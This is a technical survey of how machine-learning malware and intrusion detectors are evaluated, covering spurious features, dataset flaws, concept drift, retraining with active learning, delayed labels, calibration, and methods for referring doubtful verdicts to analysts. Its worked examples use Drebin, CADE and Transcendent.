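*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) shows this failure in Android malware detectors. In public collections of apps, most of the malware comes from Chinese stores and most of the harmless apps come from Google Play. The researchers trained two published detectors, Drebin and Opseqs, on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores. When they replaced the malicious apps with 1,000 malicious ones from Google Play, Drebin's recall fell from 96.4% to 84.6% and Opseqs's from 88.3% to 73.4%. The web address play.google.com was among the five features that counted most towards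 a harmless verdict. Drebin's accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so the problem would have been easy to miss from accuracy alone.

The same researchers examined a neural network that searches code for security flaws. In its training data, 115 of the 116 code snippets that set aside a 32-byte block of memory were safe, and the network relied heavily on such numbers. At the same false-positive rate, a simpler model with an eighteenth of the parameters caught 96.3% of the flawed snippets, while the network caught 81.8%.

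Arp and colleagues found a similar weakness in a test of Kitsune, an intrusion detector that combines 13 neural networks and measures 115 features of each packet. The test data recorded an attack by Mirai, malware that takes over cameras and other connected devices. They replaced Kitsune with a rule that only counted packets in each ten-second window. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the rule caught 99.6% of the attack, while Kitsune caught 88.2%. Ordinary traffic in the recording seems to stop when the attack begins, so almost any measure of traffic volume would have worked. On a real network, the infection would probably account for a tiny part of the traffic.

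Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers from leading security conferences of the 2010s for ten mistakes, and every paper had at least three. In 90% of the papers, the data was at least partly unrepresentative of the real problem. In 20%, the model had clearly learned incidental patterns, and many papers did not explain enough about their models to rule this out. These numbers may not hold for current work.

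The problem persists. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Campos (2026) found that models detected cross-site scripting surprisingly well in the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset. This attack plants malicious code in a web page, and defenders normally recognise it from the text sent to the site. The dataset contains no such text, only sizes, timings and counts. Campos suspects that the models learned some quirk of how the dataset's makers staged the attack, such as its timing. If so, they would miss the same attack launched with a different tool.

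More representative data would reduce these errors, but it is hard to get. *Machine Learning in Computer Security is Difficult to Fix*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that collecting it at scale may even be impossible, because defenders keep updating their systems and attackers keep changing their methods.

### New campaigns and new networks

A single attack can produce thousands of nearly identical flows. If researchers shuffle all the flows before splitting them into training and test data, they test the model on near-copies of its training examples. Campos followed this common practice on the original CIC-IDS2017 data, and a random forest caught 99.7% of attack flows. Campos then held out whole attack campaigns, so that no flow from a tested attack appeared in training. The random forest caught at most 38.2%, and XGBoost 47.4%. Campos also changed some of the models' settings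 between the two tests, so the new split may not explain the entire drop.

Part of the failure came from the dataset, whose makers had split some connections wrongly and mislabelled others. On the corrected version, with campaigns still held out, XGBoost caught 91.2% of attack flows and the random forest 88.8%. Many earlier failures on CIC-IDS2017 may therefore be due as much to bad labels as to machine learning. However, Zaro also used corrected data and still found large drops in performance when a whole kind of attack was missing from the training data.

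Campos also trained models on one network and tested them on another, using the original CIC-IDS2017 and CIC-IDS2018 data. The two networks had different layouts, but the attacks staged on them were similar and largely used the same tools.

| Training data | Test data | Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2018 | Random forest | 68.3% | 89.7% |
| 2017 | 2018 | AdaBoost | 36.7% | 87.7% |
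| 2017 | 2018 | XGBoost | 23.5% | 99.6% |
| 2018 | 2017 | Random forest | 40.1% | 53.8% |
| 2018 | 2017 | AdaBoost | 63.3% | 32.5% |
| 2018 | 2017 | XGBoost | 29.5% | 25.6% |

No model did well in both directions, and the best model in the first direction was not the best in the second. But the change of network may not have been the main difficulty for the random forest. When Campos trained it on the 2018 network and held out campaigns from that same network, it caught at most 68.6% of the attacks, almost the same share as after training on 2017. XGBoost did do worse when the network changed, falling from 42.9% to 23.5%.

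Other researchers have found similar losses. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), a random forest was 95.08% accurate on one dataset and 99.79% on another, but its accuracy dropped sharply when it was trained on one and tested on the other. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) cites a test on networks of connected devices, including industrial ones, in which models lost up to 30 points of F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Companies that install a vendor's model unchanged take the same risk, and they usually lack the labeled data that would reveal a loss.

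### What classifiers do catch

Classifiers can still be very good at catching new versions of old attacks, which is where signatures are weakest. Zaro's classifiers kept catching between 90.9% and 99.7% of known attacks after moderate changes to the attacks' features. Those changes were simulated, and some of the altered flows may not be possible on a real network. (Attackers can also deliberately shape an attack so that a classifier scores it as benign.)

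On the 2018 data, both tree-based models also caught at least 94% of DoS, DDoS, password guessing and botnet traffic when each of these families was missing from training. Most of what they missed was port scanning and attacks on web applications.

Zaro and Campos both tested XGBoost on the same corrected 2017 data, so their results give a rough idea of how much the degree of novelty matters. XGBoost caught 91% of flows when the campaign was new but the training data often contained similar attacks. When the entire family was new, it caught 70% of flows, or 40% if each family counts equally. The comparison is loose because Zaro removed duplicate flows and Campos kept them. Both also tested research models on staged traffic, and commercial antivirus products may do better or worse on real files. Neither researcher ran signatures against the same attacks, so the size of the classifiers' advantage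 over signatures is unmeasured.

### How much new material attackers have

How often a detector meets new attacks depends partly on how many new ways attackers have to break in. One rough measure is the number of CVEs, the numbered public records of newly found software flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a company that tracks flaws and their use by attackers, had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November. A separate count found 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to people using AI to search code for flaws.

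Attackers have exploited only a small share of disclosed flaws. VulnCheck listed 1,363 as exploited in 2026, about 1.4% of the total, and that share has been stable. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a similar share for AI-found flaws in July. But the total has doubled, so a stable share means twice as many exploited flaws, and VulnCheck can list only exploitation that somebody has noticed. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) cites a Google finding that exploitation had grown by almost 100%.

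The percentage is somewhat suspect. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerability data, publishes the two counts separately and does not calculate a percentage from them. The total has grown partly because more organisations are now allowed to issue CVE numbers, a change that has not increased the number of exploited flaws.

A new flaw can also be open to a familiar kind of attack. In November 2026, more than 100 CVEs appeared for OpenEMR, an open-source system for medical records. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes attacks on decoy copies that VulnCheck put online in seven countries. The flaws were new but belonged to familiar types, such as SQL injection, which the drop-table alerts were meant to catch. The intruders stole database passwords and installed hidden ways back in, as intruders have done for years. A surge like this one strains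 hand-written signatures first, because a classifier trained on earlier SQL injection might recognise several of the new attacks. For a classifier, then, most of the 100,000 flaws are probably closer to new variants than to new techniques.

Faster exploitation makes novel attacks harder to handle, both for tools with human review and for fully automated ones. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Attackers were exploiting five of the OpenEMR flaws within 24 hours of the flaws receiving CVE numbers. A defender is unlikely to have had any labelled examples to train on by then.

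## How quickly does a deployed detector go out of date?

A deployed detector can become less accurate because its weights stay fixed while attackers and ordinary software keep changing. An unfamiliar attack can defeat a model on the day it is deployed. Over the following months, more and more of what the model scores becomes unfamiliar, a problem called concept drift.

### What drifts

Write *x* for an item's features and *y* for its true label, malicious or benign. The training data is a sample from the joint distribution of the two, which splits into two parts:

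P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*)

P(*x*) is how common each combination of features is, and P(*y* | *x*) is the chance that an item with those features has a given label. Either can change, and so can the set of labels.

Suppose attackers start packing an existing malware family, which means compressing or encrypting the program so that its contents look different until it runs. Files with these features used to be rare and are now common, so the distribution of features, P(*x*), has changed. *FARM* (Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón, 2026) calls this covariate drift.

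P(*y* | *x*) changes when files with the same features become more or less likely to be malicious. During the training period, IT staff might have installed nearly every copy of a certain remote-support program. If intruders later start using it to control machines they have broken into, the program's features stay the same, but a copy is much more likely to be malicious.

A new malware family adds a class, so a model that sorts malware into named families has no correct label for it. Guldemir and colleagues call this label drift. A detector that only separates malicious from benign keeps its two labels, and the new family mostly changes the distribution of its inputs, P(*x*).

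Researchers use the term inconsistently. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) limits it to changes in the relation between inputs and labels, while others count any change in the data. The broader sense is more useful here because all three changes can make a detector worse.

### Training on the future

Shuffling data before splitting it can put near-copies of training examples in the test set. It also lets a model train on malware that appeared after the malware it is tested on. If the data covers three years, the model trains on some of the third year's malware and is tested on some of the first year's, whereas a deployed detector can only learn from malware that already exists.

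*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this inflates a model's score. It tested two published detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. Drebin scores an app on its permissions, function calls and similar features, while MaMaDroid uses the pattern of calls between an app's functions. Both were scored by F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

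The Android malware detector Drebin scored 0.91 on shuffled data, but 0.58 when it was trained on data from 2014 and tested on data from the next two years. MaMaDroid, another Android malware detector, dropped from 0.83 to 0.32 in the same comparison.

Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules for a realistic test. Every training item must be older than every test item. The malicious and benign items in each test period must come from the same period, or the model may learn to tell old apps from new ones. The test data must also contain a realistic share of malware, because an unrealistic share can inflate the score. When malware made up 90% of both the training and the test data, MaMaDroid scored 0.96 even in the time-ordered test.

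The study is also the source of the often-repeated figure that performance can fall by "up to 50%". This appears to refer to MaMaDroid's drop of 51 points, which is 61% of its starting score. Drebin lost 33 points, or 36%. The starting scores came from the shuffled test, so the figure measures how much a flawed test overstated the performance of two Android detectors. Guldemir and colleagues repeat the figure with its comparison intact, but it is easy to misread as the performance a detector loses during deployment.

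### One number for a whole curve

To compare detectors that age differently, Pendlebury and colleagues defined the area under time (AUT). They divide the test data into *N* successive periods, compute a score *f* such as F1 in each, and average the neighbouring pairs:

AUT(*f*, *N*) = 1/(*N* − 1) × Σ [*f*(*k*) + *f*(*k* + 1)] / 2, summed from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1

A detector with a perfect score throughout has an AUT of 1. If a hypothetical detector scores 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.55 in five successive quarters, the averages of neighbouring quarters are 0.85, 0.75, 0.675 and 0.60. Its AUT is the mean of these four averages, about 0.72.

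A second detector that scores 0.75, 0.73, 0.72, 0.70 and 0.69 also has an AUT of 0.72. A team that retrains every quarter should prefer the first detector, and a team that can't retrain should probably prefer the second. Pendlebury and colleagues found a real example, in which Drebin beat a neural network for the first few months but had the lower AUT over 24 months, 0.58 against 0.64.

Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026), in *EXE-Bench*, object that AUT weights every period equally, however few files it contains. They weight each period by its number of files instead. If the first detector's five quarters had 400, 300, 150, 100 and 50 files, its weighted score would be 0.80. This keeps a handful of odd files from distorting the result, but here it also gives the least weight to the most recent quarter, which is the worst. The number of files in a research collection may be a poor guide to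 how many a customer will encounter.

### How much accuracy detectors lose

Drift can have almost no noticeable effect over a few weeks. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on a year of files, most of them Windows programs, and tested it on files that first appeared in the following 12 weeks. It caught 94.5% of the malware at a 1% false-positive rate. They concluded that their features withstand several weeks of drift.

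The result was worse for 75 malware families that were missing from training. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, was 0.90 on these families, compared with 0.997 for the same kind of model on the full test. Part of that gap arises because malware made up half of the full test but under 1% of the test on new families.

Four studies from 2026 cover longer periods. *AsmRAG* (2026) followed a standard Windows classifier for about 18 months. Ponte and colleagues trained 30 Windows detectors on files from 2017 or earlier and tested them on files dated 2019 to 2022. *Moirae* (2026) tested Android detectors on each year's apps from 2017 to 2021. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) trained detectors on Android apps from 2013 and tested them on apps up to 2025.

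| Study | Detector | Training data | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AsmRAG* | Windows, EMBER features | Before June 2023 | F1 0.95 (mid-2023) | 0.91 (second half of 2024) |
| Ponte and colleagues | Windows, decision trees on EMBER features | Up to 2017 | F1 0.99 (same period) | 0.78 (2019–2022) |
| Ponte and colleagues | Windows, MalConv neural network on raw bytes | Up to 2017 | F1 0.99 (same period) | 0.52 (2019–2022) |
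| *Moirae* | Android, CL-Malware | 2011–2016 | Accuracy 92% (2017) | 62% (2021) |
| Kamol and colleagues | Android, LightGBM decision trees | 2013 | F1 0.92 (2014) | 0.40 (2016–2017), 0.36 (2018–2025) |

There are reasons to be cautious about the larger losses. Ponte and colleagues took their later files from a different collection, which may explain some of the drop. For CL-Malware in 2021, *MARD* (2026) reports an accuracy of 71%, about ten points higher than *Moirae* does. A model from 2013 would also probably no longer be in use today.

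Kamol and colleagues' decision trees also deteriorated less than F1 suggests. In 2018–2025 they still ranked a malicious app above a benign one about 84% of the time, down from 98% in 2014. Some of the drop in F1 may therefore come from a threshold that no longer suits the scores. Moving the threshold would take less work than retraining, but a team would still need recent labels to know where to put it.

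### What ages fastest

Android detectors seem to age faster than Windows ones. Drebin averaged only 0.58 over two years of testing, while the Windows classifier in *AsmRAG* lost about four points in 18 months. But the studies used different models, periods and shares of malware, so the comparison is only suggestive. Drift also affects detectors that never examine a file. *DRIFT* (2026) tested three detectors of algorithmically generated domain names, which malware uses to reach its controllers. All three missed sharply more of these names as the time since training increased.

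The choice of features may matter more than the platform. The best detector in Ponte and colleagues' test used expert-chosen properties of Windows programs, and it was the only one of the 30 to average above 0.70 on the later files. Most of the others learned directly from raw bytes. The neural network that outlasted Drebin used the same expert-chosen features as Drebin, so neural networks don't always age badly.

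Kamol and colleagues compared features taken from an Android app's code and settings, its behaviour in a sandbox, and the structure of its function calls. The call-structure features drifted most, perhaps because each Android update changes the functions available to apps. The features from code and settings drifted least.

Benign apps changed more than malware in the same data, most of all in their call structure. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) cites an earlier Android study which found that benign apps contributed very little to the loss of performance. The two findings can both hold, because benign apps may change a lot and still be classified as benign, while a small change in malware can be enough for the detector to miss it.

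Detectors built on language models appear to stay accurate for longer. The one in *Moirae*, which was not trained on the older apps, kept its accuracy between about 87% and 92% from 2017 to 2021, although its recall fell to about 77% in the last year. *MARD* reports a similar result. However, a language model available in 2026 has probably learned from text written after 2021, including reports on the malware in the test. That would break the rule against training on future data. Only a test on malware newer than the language model would show whether these detectors do stay accurate for longer.

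### Three ways to retrain

The simplest remedy is to retrain on a fixed schedule. Pendlebury and colleagues retrained both detectors every month with correct labels for all the new apps, 71,988 in total. Drebin's AUT rose from 0.58 to 0.82, and MaMaDroid's from 0.32 to 0.68. Still, neither detector matched its score on shuffled data. An extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), likewise found that retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

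A team can also retrain only when a monitor detects drift. Mishra and Stamp (2025), in *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, found that this generally came within 1% of the accuracy of scheduled retraining. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, extended the work with several kinds of monitor. One learns a boundary around a batch of 50 files and counts how many files in the next batch fall outside it. If the ratio of files outside to files inside changes by more than a set amount, the software retrains the classifier.

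A neural network reached 94.8% accuracy with another monitor, which tracks how neatly successive batches form clusters, compared with 96.7% with scheduled retraining and 82.5% with none. Using the monitor avoided more than 58% of the scheduled retraining.

These results probably overstate what a security team would get. The classifiers distinguished malware families from one another, not malware from benign files. The researchers also tuned the models on the test data, so they describe the results as an upper bound. Each monitor examined batches from a single family, so somebody had already identified the files. In a live stream, the monitor would also react to harmless changes, such as a company-wide software update. A monitor that reads only the features cannot detect a pure change in P(*y* | *x*), such as when intruders adopt the remote-support program.

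In active learning, the software picks the items whose labels would improve the model most, and analysts label only those. Pendlebury and colleagues tried the common version, which picks the items with the least certain predictions, and retrained the model every month.

| Apps labelled over 24 months | Share of all apps | Drebin's AUT | MaMaDroid's AUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.58 | 0.32 |
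| 709 | 1% | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 1,788 | 2.5% | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| 3,589 | 5% | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 7,189 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 71,988 | 100% | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Labelling about one app a day gave Drebin 54% of the improvement that came from labelling every app, and gave MaMaDroid 38%. Labelling about five a day, or 3,589 over two years, gave both more than 80%. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 items a day by hand, so 3,589 labels would take about 45 days of work. That is manageable for many companies. But a busy one may see far more than the test's 3,000 apps a month, and nobody knows whether the same number of labels would help as much there.

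More labels do not always help much. Kamol and colleagues gave two published methods between 50 and 400 labels a month, and the choice of method mattered far more than the number of labels. On apps from 2018 to 2025, the better method's F1 rose from 0.62 with 50 labels to 0.70 with 200, and stayed close to that with 400. The other method, CADE, never got above about 0.21, which is worse than the 0.36 of the decision trees that were never updated, though the underlying models differ.

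Choosing the items the model is least certain about also leaves out attacks that it confidently scores as benign, such as the database theft. Once analysts identify a new family, a model may need only a few examples to learn it. Guldemir and colleagues' system reached an F1 of 0.85 on new families from a small number of labelled samples, and 0.94 after full retraining. The system's task was to name the family, which is easier once somebody has established that the files are malware.

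### Why the labels arrive late

Retraining quickly only helps if the labels are right, and early labels are often wrong. VirusTotal is a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that none of these products detected at first. At least 30 days later, enough products flagged each file for the researchers to label it malicious. A company that retrained its model every night on the first day's verdicts would have labeled all of these files harmless in its training data.

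Waiting to train on new samples makes their labels more accurate but leaves the model more out of date. Pendlebury and colleagues used apps no newer than 2016 because earlier research had found that antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle. Few security teams could wait that long. One compromise is to retrain on recent labels and correct them as later scans come in, which requires keeping the old files or at least their features.

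Late labels also rule out the most direct way to detect drift, watching the model's error rate. Kalný and colleagues note that error-based methods are the most common but have limited use against malware, because they need true labels immediately.

### When nobody reviews the verdicts

Security teams get many of their own labels from triage, because an analyst who investigates an alert and records it as an attack or a false alarm has also labelled an example. If a tool closes or blocks items without review, the team gets no such labels for those items, including the ones that would reveal the tool's errors.

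Suppose a company scans 100,000 files a month. Its detector flags some, analysts check those, and the software closes the rest without human review. In January, 100 of the files are malicious, and the detector catches 90. Over the year, a new malware family appears that the detector always misses, while the old attacks continue as before.

| Month | Malicious files | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Measured accuracy | True recall |
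|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 47% | 99.90% | 90% |
| June | 150 | 90 | 60 | 100 | 47% | 99.90% | 60% |
| December | 200 | 90 | 110 | 100 | 47% | 99.90% | 45% |

Measured accuracy stays at 99.90% all year while recall falls by half, because every closed file is counted as correctly closed when nobody has evidence to the contrary. Even true accuracy would fall only from 99.89% to 99.79%. If attackers replaced their old malware with the new family instead of adding to it, the analysts would find fewer real attacks, but they could easily mistake this for a drop in the number of attacks. It is hard to know how often this happens in working SOCs, since the affected SOCs would lack the labels to show it.

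Retraining on these records would add the 110 missed files to the training set as benign examples, and the new model would learn to pass them with more confidence. Monthly retraining would repeat the error. Active learning doesn't solve this unless the model is uncertain about the new family.

Blocking files without review causes the opposite error. If the software deletes a harmless file and the file's owner doesn't complain, the file stays in the records as malware, and the next model learns to block others like it. Deleting the file may also destroy the evidence needed to correct the label.

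Some labels still come from users' reports, investigations of break-ins and other companies' antivirus products. Joyce and colleagues found their 6,315 files through later scans, without an analyst reading each one. But these sources tend to be slow, and they are weakest for attacks aimed at a single company, because nobody else may ever scan the files used in them.

The company could instead have analysts check a random sample of closed files, which gives an unbiased estimate of what the detector misses. But in December only about one closed file in 900 is malicious, so a sample of 500 has a 42% chance of containing at least one. For a 95% chance, the analysts would need to check about 2,700 files, which would take 34 days at 80 files a day. They would find missed attacks sooner by concentrating on files unlike the training data, provided the software can identify those files.

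## Can a detector tell when it is out of its depth?

A detector can partly tell, because software can measure how unsure a model is about an item, or how little the item resembles the training data, and send the most doubtful items to a person. But in a recent test of 16 such measures on Android apps, the 400 apps that even the best measure ranked most doubtful included fewer than a third of a month's errors. These measures cannot distinguish an attack from ordinary activity if their features match.

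### Scores and probabilities

Training a model to output scores between 0 and 1 doesn't make those scores probabilities. The formula that scored the laptops turned distance from a boundary into a number, and nobody had checked what fraction of laptops with a given score were malicious. A model is calibrated if its scores match these fractions, so that about 90% of the files it scores around 0.9 are malicious.

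Researchers often measure the mismatch between a detector's confidence and its accuracy as expected calibration error. They group verdicts by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Suppose a model is 95% confident about 600 files and right on 80% of them. It is 70% confident about another 400 and right on 65%. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

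A team can correct the scores without retraining the model by fitting a curve that maps each raw score to how often files with that score are malicious. The curve is fitted on labelled files that the model did not train on. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to one model's scores and a more flexible rising curve to another's, using UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of network traffic.

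A calibration curve stays accurate only while new data resembles the data used to build it. Suppose 1,000 of last year's files scored around 0.1 and 100 of them were malicious, so the score was well calibrated. This year the team sees a similar 1,000 files, plus 500 from a new malware family that also score around 0.1. Of these 1,500 files, 600 (40%) are malicious, but their calibrated score is still 0.1. The team can't see the change until somebody labels the new files.

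Calibration also barely changes the order of the scores. The database theft, with its one-in-a-billion score, would stay at the bottom of the list after any such correction. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, add that a perfectly calibrated model can be useless for finding errors. If a model is right 92% of the time and reports 92% confidence in every verdict, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence doesn't help pick out the wrong verdicts. Confidence helps decide which cases to refer to people only if it is lower for wrong verdicts than for right ones.

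### A threshold for doubt

The simplest scheme, deferring every score between two thresholds, is known as a reject option. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trace research on it back to 1970. Suppose a wrong verdict costs 1 and a referral costs *c*. A verdict with probability *p* of being right costs 1 − *p* on average, so the model should decide only if *p* is at least 1 − *c*. If a referral costs a tenth as much as an error, the model decides at 90% confidence or more and refers every score between 0.1 and 0.9. (Missed attacks usually cost more than false alarms, which moves both limits.)

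Chowdhury and Tanvir used a much narrower band, treating calibrated scores from 0.45 to 0.55 as highly uncertain and escalating all of them. In their simulation, which involved no real analysts, trusting raw confidence led to more missed attacks. However, they assumed that an analyst who trusts raw confidence escalates only alerts scored at least 0.7, instead of 0.5. Raising the threshold can never reduce the number of missed attacks, so the simulation could not have shown fewer.

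Whether a team can use a reject option depends largely on how many items the detector refers to analysts. If an organisation checks 100,000 items a day and the detector refers 2% of them, analysts have 2,000 cases to review. At 12 cases an hour, that takes about 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts on nothing else. A typical SOC has 2 to 10 staff. Ten analysts spending 80% of their shifts on referred cases could review 768 a day, which allows a referral rate of just under 0.8%.

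Faster reviews would help. *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an analyst needs from 1 minute for a harmless alert to 4.5 minutes for a critical one. At two minutes each, the 2,000 cases would take 67 hours, still more than most SOCs could spare.

### How typical is an item of its class?

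A model's confidence is high when an item fits one class much better than the other, even if it fits neither well. Conformal evaluation instead measures how typical the item is of the class the model chose. *Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) applied it to malware, and *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) developed faster versions under the name Transcendent.

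The method needs a nonconformity measure, a number that is larger the less an item resembles a class. The software computes it for a set of labelled calibration examples. When a new item arrives, the model labels it, and the software computes the item's nonconformity α with respect to that label. It then calculates a p-value:

p = (calibration examples of that class with nonconformity of at least α) / (all calibration examples of that class)

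Suppose the model labels a file benign, and 4 of 1,000 benign calibration files are at least as unusual as this one. The p-value is 0.004. If the threshold for benign verdicts is 0.02, the software rejects the verdict and refers the file. Malicious verdicts have their own threshold. Transcendent sets both thresholds by trying many random pairs on the calibration data. It keeps the pair with the best F1 on accepted items among those that reject no more than a chosen share, which was 15% in the main experiment.

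Barbero and colleagues trained the malware detector Drebin on Android apps from 2014 and tested it on the following 48 months without retraining. With the most successful version of the rejection software, the area under time for F1 (roughly the average F1 over the test period) was 0.48 on all apps and 0.95 on the apps that the software kept. Thresholds on Drebin's own probabilities raised it only from 0.46 to 0.53.

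It is harder to say how many correct verdicts the software threw out. In two of the three versions, F1 on the rejected apps was zero in every month, which means the model had caught none of the rejected malware. Barbero and colleagues conclude that the model would have misclassified all the rejected apps. But F1 ignores benign apps that a model correctly clears, so the model may have been right about some of the rejected benign apps.

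The workload also grew. The 15% limit should have produced about 20 rejections a day, but the average was 26, and the rate rose each year as the apps changed. For the organisation with 100,000 items a day, rejecting 15% would mean 15,000 cases a day, which would take analysts 1,250 hours to review.

Whether conformal evaluation catches a novel attack depends heavily on the nonconformity measure. For Drebin, the measure was closeness to the decision boundary, so the apps farthest from the boundary counted as the most typical. By that measure, the database theft would have a p-value of 1 because it lies farther on the benign side than the ordinary laptops do, and the software would accept the benign verdict. A measure of distance from the centre of the benign class would have flagged it. A buyer therefore learns little from a vendor's claim to use conformal evaluation unless the vendor also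 names the measure.

The 2017 results were probably also too optimistic. Jordaney and colleagues simulated drift by joining two collections of apps. Barbero and colleagues found that the malware differed far more between those collections than from year to year in their own data. This larger difference would have made unfamiliar apps easier to spot.

### Distance from known groups

*CADE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) addresses the problem of choosing a good distance by training a neural network to compress each item's features into a few numbers, seven instead of 1,340 in its Android test. Training moves examples of the same class together and examples of different classes apart. For a pair of examples at distance *d*, the penalty is *d*² if they share a class and max(0, *m* − *d*)² if they do not, where *m* is the desired separation. A further penalty applies if the original features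 cannot be rebuilt from the compressed version.

After training, the software finds the centre of each class and how far that class's examples usually lie from it. For a new item at distance *d* from the centre of class *i*, it computes:

*A*(*i*) = |*d* − median(*i*)| / MAD(*i*)

Here median(*i*) is the median distance of the class's training examples from their centre, and MAD(*i*), the median absolute deviation, measures how much those distances vary. If *A* is above 3.5 for every class, the software flags the item as unlike anything in its training data.

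The laptop example illustrates this, with the raw features standing in for the compressed ones. Suppose the median distance from the centre is 10 and the MAD is 5 in both training groups. The database theft, at 5 connections and 400 megabytes, is about 350 from the centre of the ordinary group and 399 from the centre of the scanning group. Its smaller *A* is (350 − 10) / 5 = 68, so the software flags it easily.

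CADE did well in its developers' tests. Yang, Guo and colleagues left each of eight families of Android malware out of training in turn. On average, CADE found 96% of the samples from the missing family, and 96% of the samples it flagged belonged to that family. The corresponding figures for Transcend were 90% and 76%, using the classifier's probability as its nonconformity measure. In a trial with the security company Blue Hexagon, CADE trained on 10 families of Windows malware and then detected 153 of the 160 new families that appeared in the next month. It found 94% of the samples from new families when trained on 10 families, but 80% when trained on 15.

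Both of these tests, though, used only malware, and the task was to notice a new family among known ones. A SOC needs to notice new malware among benign files, some of which are also new.

### The same methods on newer malware

Herzog and colleagues ran a harder test on 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malicious. They compared 16 combinations of a detector and a measure of doubt, including CADE and four versions of Transcendent. They trained each detector on the 2021 apps and updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps. Each month they also set a referral threshold that would have referred an average of 400 apps a month over the previous six months. They reported results for July 2022 to December 2024.

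The table shows six of the 16. DeepDrebin is a neural network that uses Drebin's features, and DRMD is a detector that learns to classify and to reject at the same time. The target referral rate averaged 11.7% of apps.

| Detector | Measure of doubt | Errors among the 400 most doubtful apps | F1, all apps | F1, kept apps | Apps referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD | Own confidence | 30.6% | 0.435 | 0.436 | 10.3% |
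| DeepDrebin | Own confidence | 30.3% | 0.385 | 0.311 | 9.9% |
| DeepDrebin | Transcendent | 26.7% | 0.384 | 0.454 | 11.4% |
| Random forest | Own confidence | 29.6% | 0.378 | 0.247 | 10.9% |
| CADE | Distance | 18.0% | 0.383 | 0.425 | 12.7% |
| CADE | Own confidence | 21.4% | 0.383 | 0.027 | 23.6% |

Picking 400 apps at random would have found 11.7% of the errors, so every measure did better than chance. But even the best measure left more than two-thirds of the errors outside the 400 apps it ranked most doubtful. A typical month had roughly 3,400 apps, and the detectors misclassified about 8% of them, or some 280. Reviewing DRMD's 400 most doubtful apps would have corrected about 85 errors and rechecked about 315 verdicts that were already right.

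For nine of the 16 combinations, removing the doubtful apps lowered F1 on the apps that remained. This can happen because F1 depends heavily on how much of the malware the model catches. If the doubtful apps include many correct but borderline detections, removing them leaves a set whose malware is mostly the kind the model confidently misses. The organisation may still catch more malware overall, since analysts can confirm the referred detections, but nobody reviews the confident misses.

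CADE's distance measure had a worse problem. Among the 1% of verdicts it ranked least doubtful, 16.8% were wrong, about twice the error rate for all apps. This is probably because its network learned to separate only the classes in its training data and placed some new malware close to one of them. Here it also had only two broad classes to learn, benign and malicious, instead of several compact families.

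The rankings also got worse over time, even with monthly updates. In the first six months, an error by DRMD had a 74% chance of ranking as more doubtful than a correct verdict, but in the last six months it had a 62% chance. This chance fell for 13 of the 16 combinations, and one ended at 48%, slightly worse than random ranking. Transcendent's rankings worsened faster than those of the detectors it was built on.

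A team that watches only accuracy could miss a decline in a detector's ability to flag its own errors. On an older dataset, DeepDrebin's F1 rose steadily with 50 new labels a month, while its chance of ranking an error as more doubtful than a correct prediction fell from 76% to 46%. The review workload also drifted. Most combinations referred fewer apps than planned, while using CADE's own confidence led to twice as many referrals as planned.

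All of these detectors classified Android apps using much the same features, so detectors of malicious emails or logins may behave differently. Herzog and colleagues also assumed that the monthly labels arrived immediately and were always correct, which probably makes the results look better than they would in practice.

### Training the model and the hand-over rule together

The methods so far ignore who receives the case. Learning to defer takes the person's accuracy into account. Mozannar and Sontag train a classifier *h* and a hand-over rule *r* to minimise the errors of the whole arrangement:

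*L*(*h*, *r*) = expected value of [1 if *r* keeps the case and *h* is wrong] + [1 if *r* hands it over and the expert is wrong]

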